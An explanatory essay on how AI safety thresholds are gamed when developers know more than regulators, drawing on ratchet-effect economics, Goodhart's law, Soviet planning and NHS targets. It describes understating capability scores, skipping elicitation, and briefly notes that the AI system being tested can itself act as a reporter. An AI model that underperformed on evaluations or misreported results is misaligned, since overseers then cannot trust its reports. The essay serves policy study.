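# How safety thresholds for AI are gamed and ratcheted when the party being judged knows more than the one who sets them

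## What is a safety threshold, and who knows whether it has been met?

A safety threshold for AI is a stated level of capability, risk, safeguard performance or computing power at which a duty, restriction or permission begins. For example, a company might promise not to release a model that could help a novice build a biological weapon until certain protections are in place. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of such promises in 2023, and the first company policy of this type followed that September. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve developers had published one by December 2025, and nine of the twelve policies contained capability thresholds. California's Senate Bill 53 now obliges large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, and signatories to the European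 Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI take on similar obligations.

The developer is usually the one who then determines which side of the threshold a given model falls on. It has the model and the test results, and it stands to gain or lose a lot of money depending on the answer. Whoever set the threshold often has little more than the developer's report. Soviet planners had the same problem with their factories, and English health ministers with their hospitals, so there is an older literature to draw on.

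### Five kinds of line

Most of the public argument concerns capability thresholds, which are defined by what a model can do. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, sets two in its Preparedness Framework, High and Critical. *Path to Astra*, a post OpenAI published on 1 September 2026, put the company's Astra model at Critical for cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level. OpenAI judged that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI, not a regulator, made that decision, using a definition it wrote and evaluations it ran.

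A capability threshold needs a matching safeguard requirement, which sets how good the protections must be once a model crosses the threshold. Under version 2 of OpenAI's framework, a High model must have robust safeguards before release, and a Critical model must have them during development. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) describes the pair as an if-then rule: if a measured indicator of risk reaches one level, a measured indicator of control must reach another. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, wants a rule of this kind in American law. It would allow a block on training or using a model if its capabilities passed set limits without a matching improvement in safeguards, according to InfoCom's Greek-language report *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

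Risk thresholds concern how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. A well-defined one would resemble an engineering standard, such as a chance below one in a million per year of an accident that kills a thousand people. Stelling and colleagues graded all twelve company policies on how well they define the risk the company will tolerate, and every one scored below 25%. Their thresholds often rely on words like "severe" or "acceptable" without attaching a measurable condition to them. Meta's framework, as *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* quotes it, contains a "critical risk threshold", at which Meta undertakes to stop development if it cannot mitigate the risk. But Meta defines this threshold by how far a model would uniquely enable a catastrophic scenario, so it closely resembles a capability threshold.

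The amount of computation used in training is the crudest measure and probably the easiest to apply. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or individual arithmetic steps. A developer can estimate that figure before training starts, without testing the model. But two models trained with the same amount of computation can differ widely in what they can do.

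Finally, quotas permit a set quantity over a period, such as ten safeguard failures a year or a fixed amount of computing power a quarter. AI has no perfect current example, but a proposed speed limit on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better AI models, comes close. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists this limit among its principles for legislation. The proposal includes a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model may work on its successors, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). If every generation had to wait that long before helping to build the next, at most about six generations could follow one another in a year at 60 days, and four at 90. Anthropic, which Amodei heads, plans to try a voluntary wait of 14 days, according to InfoCom.

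### Setter and reporter

Economists call a party that wants something done the principal, and the party that does it on the principal's behalf the agent. Problems arise when the two want different things and the agent knows more. For safety thresholds, the principal is whoever sets or revises the threshold (the setter), and the agent is whoever supplies the evidence (the reporter). The clearest example is a regulator and a developer, but an outside evaluator can also be a reporter, and so, in a sense, can the AI system being tested.

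The same company can also set the threshold and be judged by it. Senate Bill 53 leaves large developers to define their own thresholds and exposes them to fines of up to 1 million dollars for each violation of their own frameworks, though Stelling and colleagues point out that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear. The European code likewise leaves signatories to define their own risk tiers, as long as the tiers are measurable and the model has not yet reached at least one of them. This gives developers an obvious reason to write thresholds that are hard to breach. The legislature, or the public behind it, is still a principal of sorts, but it has let the agent set the thresholds.

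The agent's advantage takes two forms, hidden information and hidden action. Suppose a developer has a set of 100 hacking tasks, and extra duties begin when a model solves 50. In an afternoon's run on default settings, the model solves 38. After a month of work, with better tools and several attempts at each task, it solves 61. The developer then has hidden information, because it knows that the model can solve 61 tasks and the setter does not. The month of work is hidden action, meaning conduct that the setter cannot observe. The developer could have skipped that work, and then nobody, including the developer, would have known that the model could solve 61 tasks.

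Elicitation is the testers' term for this effort to bring out the most that a model can do. Seven of the twelve policies in METR's survey include an intention to do it. An outsider who receives the number 38 has little evidence for judging whether the developer did so.

The two forms need different remedies. If a developer is hiding what it knows, the setter can try to make disclosure worthwhile. That doesn't help when the developer has deliberately avoided finding out, and a penalty for concealing known results can even backfire, because it makes ignorance more attractive.

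### Goodhart's law and three kinds of gaming

These problems would matter less if there were a measure that developers could not manipulate. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity as a candidate. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, and a lower value means better prediction. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), Pachocki put GPT-3.5 at a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 at about 0.91. OpenAI's models began to resolve open mathematics problems at about 0.76, and the company expects further transformative capabilities between roughly 0.68 and 0.70. Pachocki wants developers to agree not to cross certain limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until monitoring of AI behaviour has reached a concrete milestone.

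InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), relaying the technology site TechCrunch, reports that the figures come from test data drawn from OpenAI's own internal code and that third parties cannot verify them, which is another case of hidden information. A second difficulty would remain even if everyone could check the numbers.

The economist Charles Goodhart described it after Britain had tried to control inflation through targets for the money supply. In the 1984 wording that Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, quote, a regularity that someone has found in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed on it for control purposes". People change their conduct when they know that others will use the data to control them. (The popular version, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target,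 leaves out this mechanism.)

The link between perplexity and capability is a regularity of this type. It held while no developer had to keep its perplexity above an agreed value. Under a limit of 0.70, a developer can leave perplexity where it is and raise capability by other means, such as chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model works through intermediate steps before it answers. Pachocki himself lists this among the measure's weaknesses, and it is presumably one reason he wants other measurements alongside it.

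In their study of targets in English public health care, Bevan and Hood use "gaming" to mean meeting a target without serving its purpose, or letting performance decline where no target applies. They take three kinds of gaming from the Soviet record.

Ratchet effects arise when whoever sets the targets bases next year's target on this year's performance. A manager who expects to stay in the job then has a reason not to exceed the target by much. Bevan and Hood quote the economist Alec Nove's remark that "a wise director fulfils the plan 105 per cent, but never 125 per cent". An AI developer whose filter stops 99% of attempts at misuse might report 96%, because it expects the regulator to turn any higher figure into next year's minimum.

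Threshold effects occur when everyone must meet the same standard. Those below it have a reason to improve and those above it have a reason to let their performance decline, so results cluster near the standard. For example, a developer that must stop 95% of attacks might move its engineers to other work once its filter stops 95.1%.

Output distortion means reaching the target at the expense of something important that nobody measures. For example, a developer might train its model to refuse every prompt in a published misuse test, even though it still answers rephrased versions of the same requests.

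In Bevan and Hood's account, these problems trade off against one another. Giving each reporter its own target based on its past performance reduces the crowding but strengthens the ratchet effect. Applying one standard across the whole system has the opposite effect.

### Two ways for a limit to ratchet upward

People also use "ratchet" for both tightening and loosening. In the older sense, the setter raises a requirement after good performance. But people also say a limit has ratcheted upward when a system reaches it and the setter then permits more. "The limit went up" can describe either change, although the incentives are opposite.

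The first case is tightening, which can give a developer a reason to understate how well its filter works. Suppose the rule requires a filter that stops 95% of attacks, and the developer has one that stops 98%. Reporting 98% would be worth 2 million dollars in reputation this year, but the setter would respond by making 98% the minimum. Holding that level against new kinds of attack would cost the developer 5 million dollars more next year, so it is 3 million dollars better off reporting 95%.

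Suppose a rule forbids models that solve more than 50 of the 100 hacking tasks, and a developer could build one that solves 60. Holding back earns the developer nothing. Going ahead earns it 10 million dollars if the setter raises the limit to 60 once the model is built, and costs it 4 million dollars in penalties and delay if the setter keeps the limit at 50. If p is the probability that the setter raises the limit, the expected value of going ahead is 10p − 4(1 − p) million dollars, which is positive when p exceeds 4/14, or about 29%. Each time a setter loosens a limit, developers have reason to raise their estimate of p. A developer that expects a higher limit also has less reason to hide its model's abilities, since it may gain by showing the setter how far it has already come.

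A setter can instead tie loosening to evidence of safety. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, a post of 30 November 2026 by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's chief executive and president, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) becomes relative to people. The limits could change as confidence in safety techniques grows. This improves on the example above because developers could not move a limit just by reaching it. But they would then have an incentive to game the evidence about safety, much of which they also supply. Pachocki's version has the same weakness. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), citing Reuters, notes that he leaves open what the milestone is, how anyone would measure it and who would verify it.

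Stelling and colleagues found that without change logs and stated reasons, outside observers cannot easily tell a legitimate adaptation from a weakened commitment. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI began rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August 2026 after Astra neared a critical threshold, and a rewrite at such a moment could be either.

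### Which way a false report leans

Whether a developer gains from a higher or lower score depends on the test. A low score on a test of dangerous capability saves the developer from new duties, and so does a high score on a test of safeguards. A sceptic who takes ten points off every score will correct an inflated safeguard score but make an understated capability score less accurate. Perplexity runs the other way from most capability scores, since a lower number means a more capable model, so a developer that wanted its model to seem harmless would have to report a higher one.

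Companies have a commercial reason not to understate what their models can do. A company that sells its model as the best available at finding software flaws will struggle to present it to a regulator as a poor hacker. Some reports also go against the company's apparent interest. OpenAI's designation of Astra, for example, subjected OpenAI to stricter safeguard requirements. Such a report is more credible than one that suits the company. But this is only one public case, and there would be no comparable evidence if a company failed to designate a model that qualified.

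A wrong or misleading report can be a lie, a selective account or an honest mistake. Suppose the developer with the hacking tasks publishes the number 38. If it has seen the 61 and states that 38 is the best the model can do, it is lying. If it accurately describes the afternoon's run but leaves out the month of testing that followed, every sentence in the report is true, but the evidence is selective. If faulty software marked correct solutions as failures during that month, so that the developer got 38 and believes it, the report is an honest mistake. The setter sees the same 38 in all three cases. To tell them apart, it would have to know which runs took place, what they produced and what the developer made of them, and the developer holds all of that information.

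Bevan and Hood give a similar list of what may have happened when a controller hears that a target has been met. All may be well. The organisation may have done what the target asked but neglected what nobody measured, or its figures may look fine while its actions defeat the target's purpose. It may also have missed the target and manipulated the data. A controller who does not know what sort of people are reporting cannot tell which of these happened.

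Bevan and Hood describe four types of reporter. "Saints" volunteer their own failures, while "honest triers" don't advertise failures but leave the data alone. "Reactive gamers" share the controller's broad goals but cheat when they have a reason and an opportunity. "Rational maniacs" reject those goals and doctor the data to hide what they are doing. Government by targets can work if the first two types predominate and stay honest, but Bevan and Hood doubt that they will, because honest reporters learn that honesty puts them at a disadvantage. A developer that spends the month, finds the 61 and reports it takes on duties that a rival avoids by spending an afternoon and reporting 38. Next time, the first developer may also spend only an afternoon.

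## Why does a limit that tightens after each good report make developers hold back?

Nove's Soviet director fulfilled the plan by 105 per cent and never by 125, giving up a bigger one-time bonus to avoid years of heavier targets. Some managers were more forthcoming. Bevan and Hood cite the economist Joseph Berliner, who wrote of "heroic periods", which he thought exceptional, when many people gave the planners the information they needed to set demanding but realistic targets.

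Workers in capitalist firms also hold back. *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988) mentions garment workers at Levi's who hid inventory to avoid looking too productive. An AI developer that understates how well its filter works has the same motive.

### How much of a bonus survives

*The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (Weitzman, 1980) treats this as a tradeoff between a reward now and harder targets later.

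A manager earns a bonus of b for each unit of output above the target. The planner then adds a share λ of this year's overshoot to next year's target, and the interest rate is r. Suppose the manager produces one extra unit this year and afterwards goes back to the old level of output. The extra unit earns b at once. Next year's target is higher by λ, so next year's bonus is lower by bλ. But the manager also overshoots by less next year, so the planner adds less to the target after that, and the increase shrinks to λ(1 − λ), then to λ(1 − λ)², and so on. Discounting each loss and adding them up gives

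bλ/(1 + r) + bλ(1 − λ)/(1 + r)² + bλ(1 − λ)²/(1 + r)³ + … = bλ/(r + λ).

Subtracting this from b leaves the real incentive to produce the extra unit:

b − bλ/(r + λ) = b/(1 + λ/r).

With an interest rate of 10% and half of any overshoot going into the next target, λ/r is 5 and the manager keeps one sixth of the bonus. If b is $1 million, the manager loses about $455,000 in present value next year, $207,000 the year after, and $94,000 the year after that. The losses over all later years total about $833,000. A planner who adds the whole overshoot to the target leaves the manager one eleventh of the bonus. Managers who expect to move on soon care less about later targets, which has the same effect as a higher interest rate. If that raises r to 0.5 and λ stays at 0.5, they keep half of the bonus.

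The planner in this calculation mechanically applies the same λ whether output rose because the manager worked hard, the factory was better than anyone thought, or they got lucky. A planner who knows that five sixths of the bonus will disappear can try to compensate by multiplying the bonus by six. This fix is much less reliable when the setter draws conclusions from what it sees and rewrites the whole scheme to suit itself.

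### A regulator that learns from the report

Laffont and Tirole study this more intelligent kind of setter. A firm must carry out a project in each of two periods. Its cost is an intrinsic cost, which only the firm knows, minus its manager's effort, which the regulator can't see. The regulator observes the final cost and pays the firm accordingly. After the first period, the regulator updates its beliefs about the firm and offers the payment scheme that now looks best to it. The firm can accept the new scheme or quit.

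In this setting, an efficient firm profits from its hidden information because it can reach the same final cost as a less efficient firm with less effort. The regulator therefore has to leave it some surplus, which economists call an information rent. If first-period results reveal exactly how efficient the firm is, it loses this rent, because the regulator will offer second-period terms that leave the firm no better off than if it quit.

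So the firm has a reason to look slightly worse than it is, and Laffont and Tirole show that the reason is always strong enough to matter. A small departure from the firm's best choice for this year barely reduces this year's profit, while the gain next year is proportional to the size of the deception. Suppose that copying a firm whose costs are d million dollars higher loses d² million this year and gains 0.9d million next year, in present value. At d = 0.1 the firm gives up 10,000 dollars to gain 90,000, or 9 times its loss. At d = 0.01 it gives up 100 dollars to gain 9,000, or 90 times its loss.

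The regulator could respond by paying more for low costs, enough to outweigh what an efficient firm gains by imitating a slightly less efficient one. But then the less efficient firm could make an extra effort for one period, reach the lower cost, collect the extra money and quit. It would lose nothing by quitting, because a regulator that knew its true costs would have left it with no surplus in the second period anyway. The payment would have to be large enough to stop the efficient firm from imitating the less efficient one, and small enough to stop the reverse. If efficiency can take any value in a range, no first-period payment scheme can do both for every type of firm, so none leads every type to reveal itself.

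What the regulator gets instead is pooling, in which firms with different hidden information behave alike. It can sometimes sort firms into a few broad groups, but in the version where the cost of effort rises with its square, Laffont and Tirole show that the cost levels of any two groups must then lie a minimum distance apart. That distance is the discount factor divided by the curvature of the cost of effort, so the more the firm cares about next year, the coarser the groups have to be. And when the regulator is only slightly unsure about efficiency, it can do no better than a single cost target for everyone unless it uses a scheme that still involves a great deal of pooling. (Laffont and Tirole could not prove that the single target is the best scheme of all.)

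In one case that Laffont and Tirole work out in full, average first-period effort under the best single target is the same as it would be without the ratchet, even though people often describe the ratchet effect as a loss of effort. The regulator expects efficient firms to coast, so it sets the target high enough to make inefficient ones work very hard. The equivalent for AI would be a minimum safeguard standard that the weakest developer can barely reach and the strongest reaches easily, without revealing how much further it could go.

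The incentive to hold back disappears if the regulator can commit to future terms. Laffont and Tirole find that such a regulator does best to offer the same scheme in both periods and ignore what it learned in the first. The efficient firm then loses nothing by revealing that it is efficient. But the commitment is hard to keep, because in the second period the regulator will visibly be paying the firm more than necessary. Laffont and Tirole doubt such promises mainly because the current administration cannot bind future ones. Private firms sometimes make these promises credible through reputation. *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined* (Bhaskar, 2013) gives the example of Lincoln Electric, which became known for never cutting its piece rate in response to what workers' output revealed.

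### Candour about a cheap safeguard

A case with only two types of AI developer shows the mechanism. A strong developer has a cheap safeguard, while a weak one can get the same results only at great expense. The regulator can't tell which is which.

Suppose a developer demonstrates a cheap safeguard and gains 3 million dollars this year through quicker approval and a better reputation. Next year the regulator, knowing that the safeguard is cheap, requires it across all of the developer's products, which costs the developer 5 million. With a discount factor of 0.9, a dollar next year is worth 90 cents today, so the new rule costs 4.5 million in present value. The developer therefore keeps the safeguard to itself, because demonstrating it would lose 1.5 million dollars overall.

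The developer would speak up if it thought the regulator was likely enough to hold back. If the probability of the new rule is p, speaking up is worth an average of 3 − 4.5p million dollars, which is positive when p is below two thirds. So the regulator in this example doesn't need a perfect reputation for restraint, but developers must believe it will leave a cheap and useful safeguard optional more than a third of the time.

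Suppose the regulator raises the reward to 5 million dollars. The strong developer gains half a million by being candid. But the weak developer can spend 4 million to put on the same demonstration for a year, perhaps by paying staff to check by hand what the strong developer's filter catches automatically. Complying with next year's rule would cost it 12 million, so it takes the 5 million, withdraws its model before the rule arrives and comes out 1 million ahead. (This assumes that the weak developer was only breaking even, so leaving costs it nothing.) The regulator has paid for a demonstration that no longer distinguishes the two developers.

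The strong developer needs a reward above 4.5 million dollars to reveal its strength, but the weak one imitates it at any reward above 4 million, so no reward separates them. If imitation cost the weak developer 6 million, any reward between 4.5 and 6 million would work. Two types can therefore be separated if they are far enough apart, and Laffont and Tirole acknowledge that the same holds for any finite number of types. *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, by Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, considered only two types and so, Laffont and Tirole note, put much less emphasis on pooling. When many developers have similar ability, imitation costs less and the range of workable rewards disappears.

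The economist Lazear argued in 1986 that strong incentives could overcome the ratchet effect without any loss of efficiency, but Gibbons showed that this depended on an unstated assumption of long-term commitment (Bhaskar, 2014, *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined*).

It is uncertain how far the threat of leaving applies to AI. A company that earns large profits in a market is unlikely to abandon it over one safety rule, but it might withdraw a single model or decline to release the next one there. A small company with little to lose could leave the market entirely.

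### When the developer is also still learning

The strong developer in that example knows its own costs, but often nobody knows the costs of a new type of safeguard. The developer and the regulator may both be finding out how hard it is to stop a new kind of attack. Bhaskar shows that this can make the ratchet effect worse, even though the developer has nothing to hide at the start.

An example based on Bhaskar's 2013 version, with illustrative percentages, shows why. Suppose both sides think there is a 50% chance that the task is easy. If it is easy, a developer succeeds 80% of the time by working hard and 60% of the time by slacking. If it is difficult, the figures are 60% and 40%. The regulator can see whether the developer succeeds but not how hard it worked, and it assumes that the developer worked hard.

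Suppose the developer and the regulator both start with a 50% estimate that the task is easy, and the developer secretly slacks. If the developer fails, the regulator thinks a serious attempt has failed and lowers its estimate to 33%. The developer knows it didn't try hard, so it lowers its own estimate only to 40%. If the developer succeeds anyway, the regulator raises its estimate to 57% and the developer to 60%. Either way, slacking in secret gives the developer private information it didn't have at the start and leaves it more optimistic than the regulator. Next year's terms will therefore be slightly more generous than the developer thinks the task warrants.

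To prevent this, the regulator has to offer stronger incentives in the first period. But the developer may then want to work harder than the regulator intended, collect the larger reward, and quit if the regulator concludes that the task is easy. Bhaskar's main result is that when effort can take any value between a minimum and a maximum, no first-period contract can produce any level in between, because a contract that stops the agent from doing slightly less makes it worthwhile to do slightly more. In related work with George Mailath, he found that the difficulty of sustaining high effort grows at least in proportion to the length of the relationship, which is a problem for a safety regime that expects many rounds of revision.

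The result depends on an agent that is always on the verge of quitting. Bhaskar finds that the problem changes form if the agent always earns a surplus, and for some parameter values the prospect of next year's contract even increases effort. A long-term contract that binds both sides solves the problem. A profitable AI developer is probably closer to the agent with a surplus, so the milder version of the theory may apply, though the developer would still have a reason to make a new safeguard look difficult.

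### Quotas that shrink to last year's use

The same reasoning applies when a good report is a low number. Suppose a regulator allows a developer 100 units of computing power a year, but cuts each year's quota to whatever the developer used the year before. The developer has a slow year and needs only 80 units, but it expects to need all 100 in every later year, when each unit will be worth $1 million to it.

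If the developer uses only 80 of its 100 units, it permanently loses 20 units a year. If those units are worth 20 million dollars a year, losing them from next year onward is equivalent to losing 200 million today at an interest rate of 10%. Running 20 units of pointless training might cost 10 million, so the developer will run it, and to the regulator it will appear to need its whole allowance. The incentive to waste units is stronger than in the Soviet case because the target in Weitzman's calculation drifts back after a single good year, while this quota can only shrink.

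A quota on safeguard failures can also tighten because of luck. Suppose failures occur at random, averaging six a year, and the quota is ten. The developer will exceed the quota in about 4% of years. After a lucky year with four failures, the regulator cuts the quota to four. The safeguard hasn't changed, but the developer will now exceed the quota in about 71% of years. A developer that foresees this might label a few harmless incidents as failures to bring a lucky year's total up to ten. Anyone who didn't know how the regulator set the quota would think the developer was being unusually honest.

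### Do people hold back in practice?

Workplace studies going back to the 1930s support the basic idea. Bhaskar cites Mathewson (1931), Roy (1952) and Edwards (1979) on "output restriction", which means deliberately producing less than one could. He adds that in these studies, workers enforced low output as a group and punished those who broke the norm. Developers might likewise hold back together, which would make it harder for a regulator to judge each one against its peers.

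Researchers have also studied the problem in laboratory experiments. Cooper, Kagel and colleagues (1999), in *Gaming against Managers in Incentive Systems*, used both Chinese students and Chinese managers as subjects, which lets researchers compare how people with and without experience of running firms play such games. Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2008), in *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, tested competition as a possible remedy. Experimenters can control what each side knows, which is impossible in a field study, but they can't establish how often real organisations hold back.

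The best evidence from real organisations goes against the ratchet effect. Matejka, Mahlendorf and Schäffer (2020), in *The Ratchet Effect*, used nine annual surveys of high-level managers and executives, from 2011 to 2019. Like earlier researchers, they found strong evidence that companies raise targets after good performance. They tested for a ratchet effect by checking whether managers thought their new targets were harder to reach. After a good year, managers tended to rate the next target as easier, so the researchers rejected the ratchet effect for this group.

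A higher target can be easier to meet if the manager's expected sales have risen by more than the target. Say a manager sells 110 units against a target of 100 and expects to sell 115 next year. If the company raises the target to 103, the manager can expect to beat it by 12 units instead of 10, so the new target is easier. A target of 106 would be harder, because the expected margin would shrink to 9.

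Matejka and colleagues found the pattern stronger where managers had more private information about future performance and where long-term commitments were more credible. The second result fits the theory, because companies that can make believable promises have less of a ratchet problem. But the study relies on managers' own reports of difficulty, and a company that wants to keep a good executive has reasons to be generous that a safety regulator lacks. Still, the study gives reason not to treat every stricter requirement as a punishment for good work.

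### Car emissions, the nearest safety rule

The American Clean Air Act of 1970 set emission standards that no existing technology could meet, according to Equitable Growth (2016). Economists call this technology-forcing regulation, because the standard is supposed to push an industry into inventing the means of meeting it. Yao (1988), in *Strategic responses to automobile emissions control*, analysed the car industry's response as a game. Puller (2006), in *The strategic use of innovation to influence regulatory standards*, summarises Yao's finding that an industry that chooses its research jointly will invest too little if the regulator cannot commit to a standard and doesn't know how much the industry could invent.

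Suppose clean air is worth 60 million dollars, and meeting the standard with today's technology would cost the industry 100 million. Research costing 10 million would cut the cost of compliance to 40 million. If the industry does the research, the regulator enforces the standard and the industry pays 50 million in total. If it doesn't, enforcement would cost more than clean air is worth, so the regulator doesn't enforce the standard and the industry pays nothing. The industry therefore skips the research, and the public loses a net benefit of 10 million.

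Lowering a standard after poor results creates the same incentive as raising a Soviet target after good ones, because in both cases looking less capable brings an easier rule. Puller reports analysts' claims that car makers delayed emission standards for several years in the 1970s by stalling. California adopted requirements for zero-emission vehicles in 1990, then rolled the schedule back several times because few vehicles that met the standard were commercially feasible. Neither episode proves that anyone held back on purpose, because deliberately slow research is hard for outsiders to distinguish from research that is simply slow.

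Puller's own contribution is to identify an opposing incentive: a firm that can comply cheaply may want a stricter rule because it will hurt competitors more. Whirlpool, for example, invested heavily in efficient refrigerators and then lobbied for stronger regulation. One of the standard competition models Puller uses shows how a stricter rule can raise such a firm's profit. Suppose two firms each have a unit cost of 3 and sell at a price of 12 minus their total output. Each earns a profit of 9. A rule that adds 1 to both firms' unit costs cuts each profit to about 7.1. If the rule instead adds 1 to one firm's unit cost and 3 to the other's, the first firm's profit rises to about 11.1 and the second's falls to about 1.8.

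### Where AI rules could have this effect

The European Union's code of practice has the clearest example of a rule that could act as a ratchet. In its *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), signatories recognise that appropriate measures will often require them to adopt "at least the state of the art", unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out systemic risk. A developer that reveals a better safeguard may therefore advance the state of the art and raise the standard that it and everyone else must meet.

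Only a leader can move the standard this way, because a developer in the middle of the field can report everything it does without changing what the best practice is. The European Commission describes the chapter as relevant only to the small number of companies that provide the most advanced models. In a group that small, each leader's disclosures affect the standard more, and tacit agreement to hold back would be easier than among hundreds of companies.

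The leader's rivals also have to meet the new standard, which is where Puller's counterforce comes in. In the earlier example, candour about a cheap safeguard earned 3 million dollars but cost 4.5 million in present value. If the new rule also drives customers worth 2 million dollars from the rivals to the leader next year, that adds 1.8 million in present value, and candour yields a net gain of 0.3 million. The prediction therefore depends on how much more the rule costs the rivals than the leader, which outsiders will rarely know.

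The duty could affect testing as well as safeguards, because the chapter applies the phrase to methods and techniques in general. Suppose a developer finds a way to draw out dangerous abilities that standard tests miss. If it publishes the method, the regulator may expect it to use it on every later model, and some of those models may then cross a capability threshold they would otherwise have stayed below. The developer therefore has a reason to keep the method to itself, or not to look for one.

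California's Senate Bill 53 could make developers cautious in a similar way even if no regulator tightens a limit, because it holds large developers to their own published frameworks. A developer whose filter stops 98% of attacks risks a fine if it promises 98% in its framework and a later version stops only 96%. It can lower that risk by promising 95%.

Customers give developers a reason to show how well their safeguards work. Laffont and Tirole point out that when an agent's future pay comes from a competitive market that rewards past performance, the agent tries to prove its efficiency rather than hide it. A developer that sells to banks or hospitals may gain more from advertising a strong safeguard than it loses from a stricter rule. This probably makes the ratchet effect weakest for safeguards that customers value, such as protection of their own data, and strongest for those that mainly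 protect outsiders, such as filters against weapons research.

None of these works documents an AI developer hiding a good safeguard, or choosing not to build one, for fear of a stricter requirement. For AI, the ratchet effect is still a prediction based on theory and on other industries. The European chapter dates only from July 2025, and the effect takes at least two rounds to appear, one in which a developer shows what it can do and another in which the setter responds. A convincing case would need internal records showing that the developer had a better result than it reported, and evidence that it expected the better result to change the rule, but few people outside the company would see either.

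## What happens to reports around a line that does not move?

If the setter never revises a limit, the ratchet effect disappears but the threshold effect remains, and results cluster just on the favourable side of the line. How many cluster there depends on how much the party being judged gains by passing and how hard it is to pass.

Suppose a developer may release a model only if its filter stops 95% of attacks. Release is worth 10 million dollars a year, and each percentage point of filter strength costs 1 million a year to maintain. A developer at 92% will pay 3 million a year to reach 95%. A developer at 80% would have to pay 15 million, so it gives up on the release. A developer at 98% can save 3 million by letting its filter slip to 95%. Once every developer has acted on these incentives, none remain between 85% and 95%, and many are at exactly 95%.

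Results can bunch at the line in the same way even when factories don't change their filters, if altering the records is cheaper than improving the filters. In audits of factories in Gujarat, India, researchers found pollution readings bunched just under the legal limit. This kind of bunching shows that people care about the line, but it doesn't show how they got those results.

A fixed minimum can even make a product less safe when two companies share the work. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) model a developer that builds a general-purpose AI model and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use. In the simplest version, customers pay for safety, the two companies share the revenue, and each company's costs rise with the square of the safety it adds.

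Suppose each unit of safety brings in 4 million dollars, which the developer and the specialist split evenly, and adding x units costs a firm x² million. With no rule, each firm adds 1 unit, so the product has 2 units of safety and each firm makes 3 million. Now a regulator requires the specialist alone to deliver at least 1.9 units. The developer can choose to add none, because the specialist has to reach 1.9 anyway. The developer's profit rises to 3.8 million, the specialist's falls to 0.19 million, and safety falls from 2 units to 1.9.

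The fix that Laufer and colleagues favour is a minimum for both firms. If the developer must add 1.1 units and the finished product must reach 2.2, each firm makes about 3.2 million, so both are better off than with no rule and the product is safer. (These numbers hold the revenue split fixed, whereas the firms in the paper bargain over it.)

### Eight minutes and four hours

England's National Health Service (NHS) ran something close to an experiment on a fixed line. From 1996, its ambulance services, called trusts, had a target of reaching 75% of immediately life-threatening calls within eight minutes. In 1999–2000 some trusts managed only 40%. From 2002–03 the government kept the target the same but made it a key part of each trust's star rating, a published score that managers could lose their jobs over. By the end of that year, Bevan and Hood report, even the worst trust had reached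 nearly 70%.

Some of the improvement was only in the records. The Commission for Health Improvement, an NHS inspectorate, found evidence that a third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" response times so that they came out below eight minutes. In an honest record, the number of calls should fall unevenly as the minutes pass, with no sudden change at eight. Bevan and Hood show a spike at eight minutes, which strongly implies that someone had moved calls from the following minute back across the line. A trust close to the 75% target could meet it by altering a small share of its records. If it had reached 720 of 1,000 urgent calls in time, it would have needed to alter only 30.

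Trusts could also affect their results without altering any recorded times. They disagreed about when the clock started, and the share of emergency calls that they classed as life-threatening ranged from under 10% to over 50%. There were strong allegations that some trusts had moved ambulance depots from the countryside into towns, where it is easier to reach many people quickly. That would help a trust reach 75%, but rural patients would wait longer and the trust would find it hard to go far beyond 75%. Bevan and Hood's figures suggest that trusts aimed to meet the target, not exceed it.

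Hospital emergency departments had a target of seeing patients within four hours, and a patient survey provided a second source of evidence. In 2002–03, 139 of 158 hospital trusts officially saw 90% of patients within four hours, but only 69% of surveyed patients said they were seen in that time. Two years later, the official figure was 96% and the survey figure was 77%. Patients may misremember how long they waited, but it is hard to see why their errors would make hospitals look worse by around 20 points both times.

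By the official count, the share of patients who spent more than four hours in emergency departments fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in the spring of 2004, even though more people were using them. The patients' own figure also got better, rising by 8 points, so at least some of the improvement was probably real. The National Audit Office found that shorter stays had made patients more satisfied.

Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland did not use star ratings, so their waits for planned hospital treatment can be compared with England's. In March 2003, almost nobody in England had officially waited more than 12 months for admission, compared with 10% of patients on the waiting lists in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland. Reported waits outside England had not generally improved. Hospitals supplied these figures too, but misreporting would have had to be enormous to explain the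 whole difference.

Hospitals also met targets in ways that were bad for patients. Some cancelled operations and brought in extra staff while inspectors were measuring waits. Some kept patients in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours of entry. One trust had a limit on how long patients could spend on trolleys, so staff put the trolleys in hallways and called them beds. In the worst case, a hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target, and 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result.

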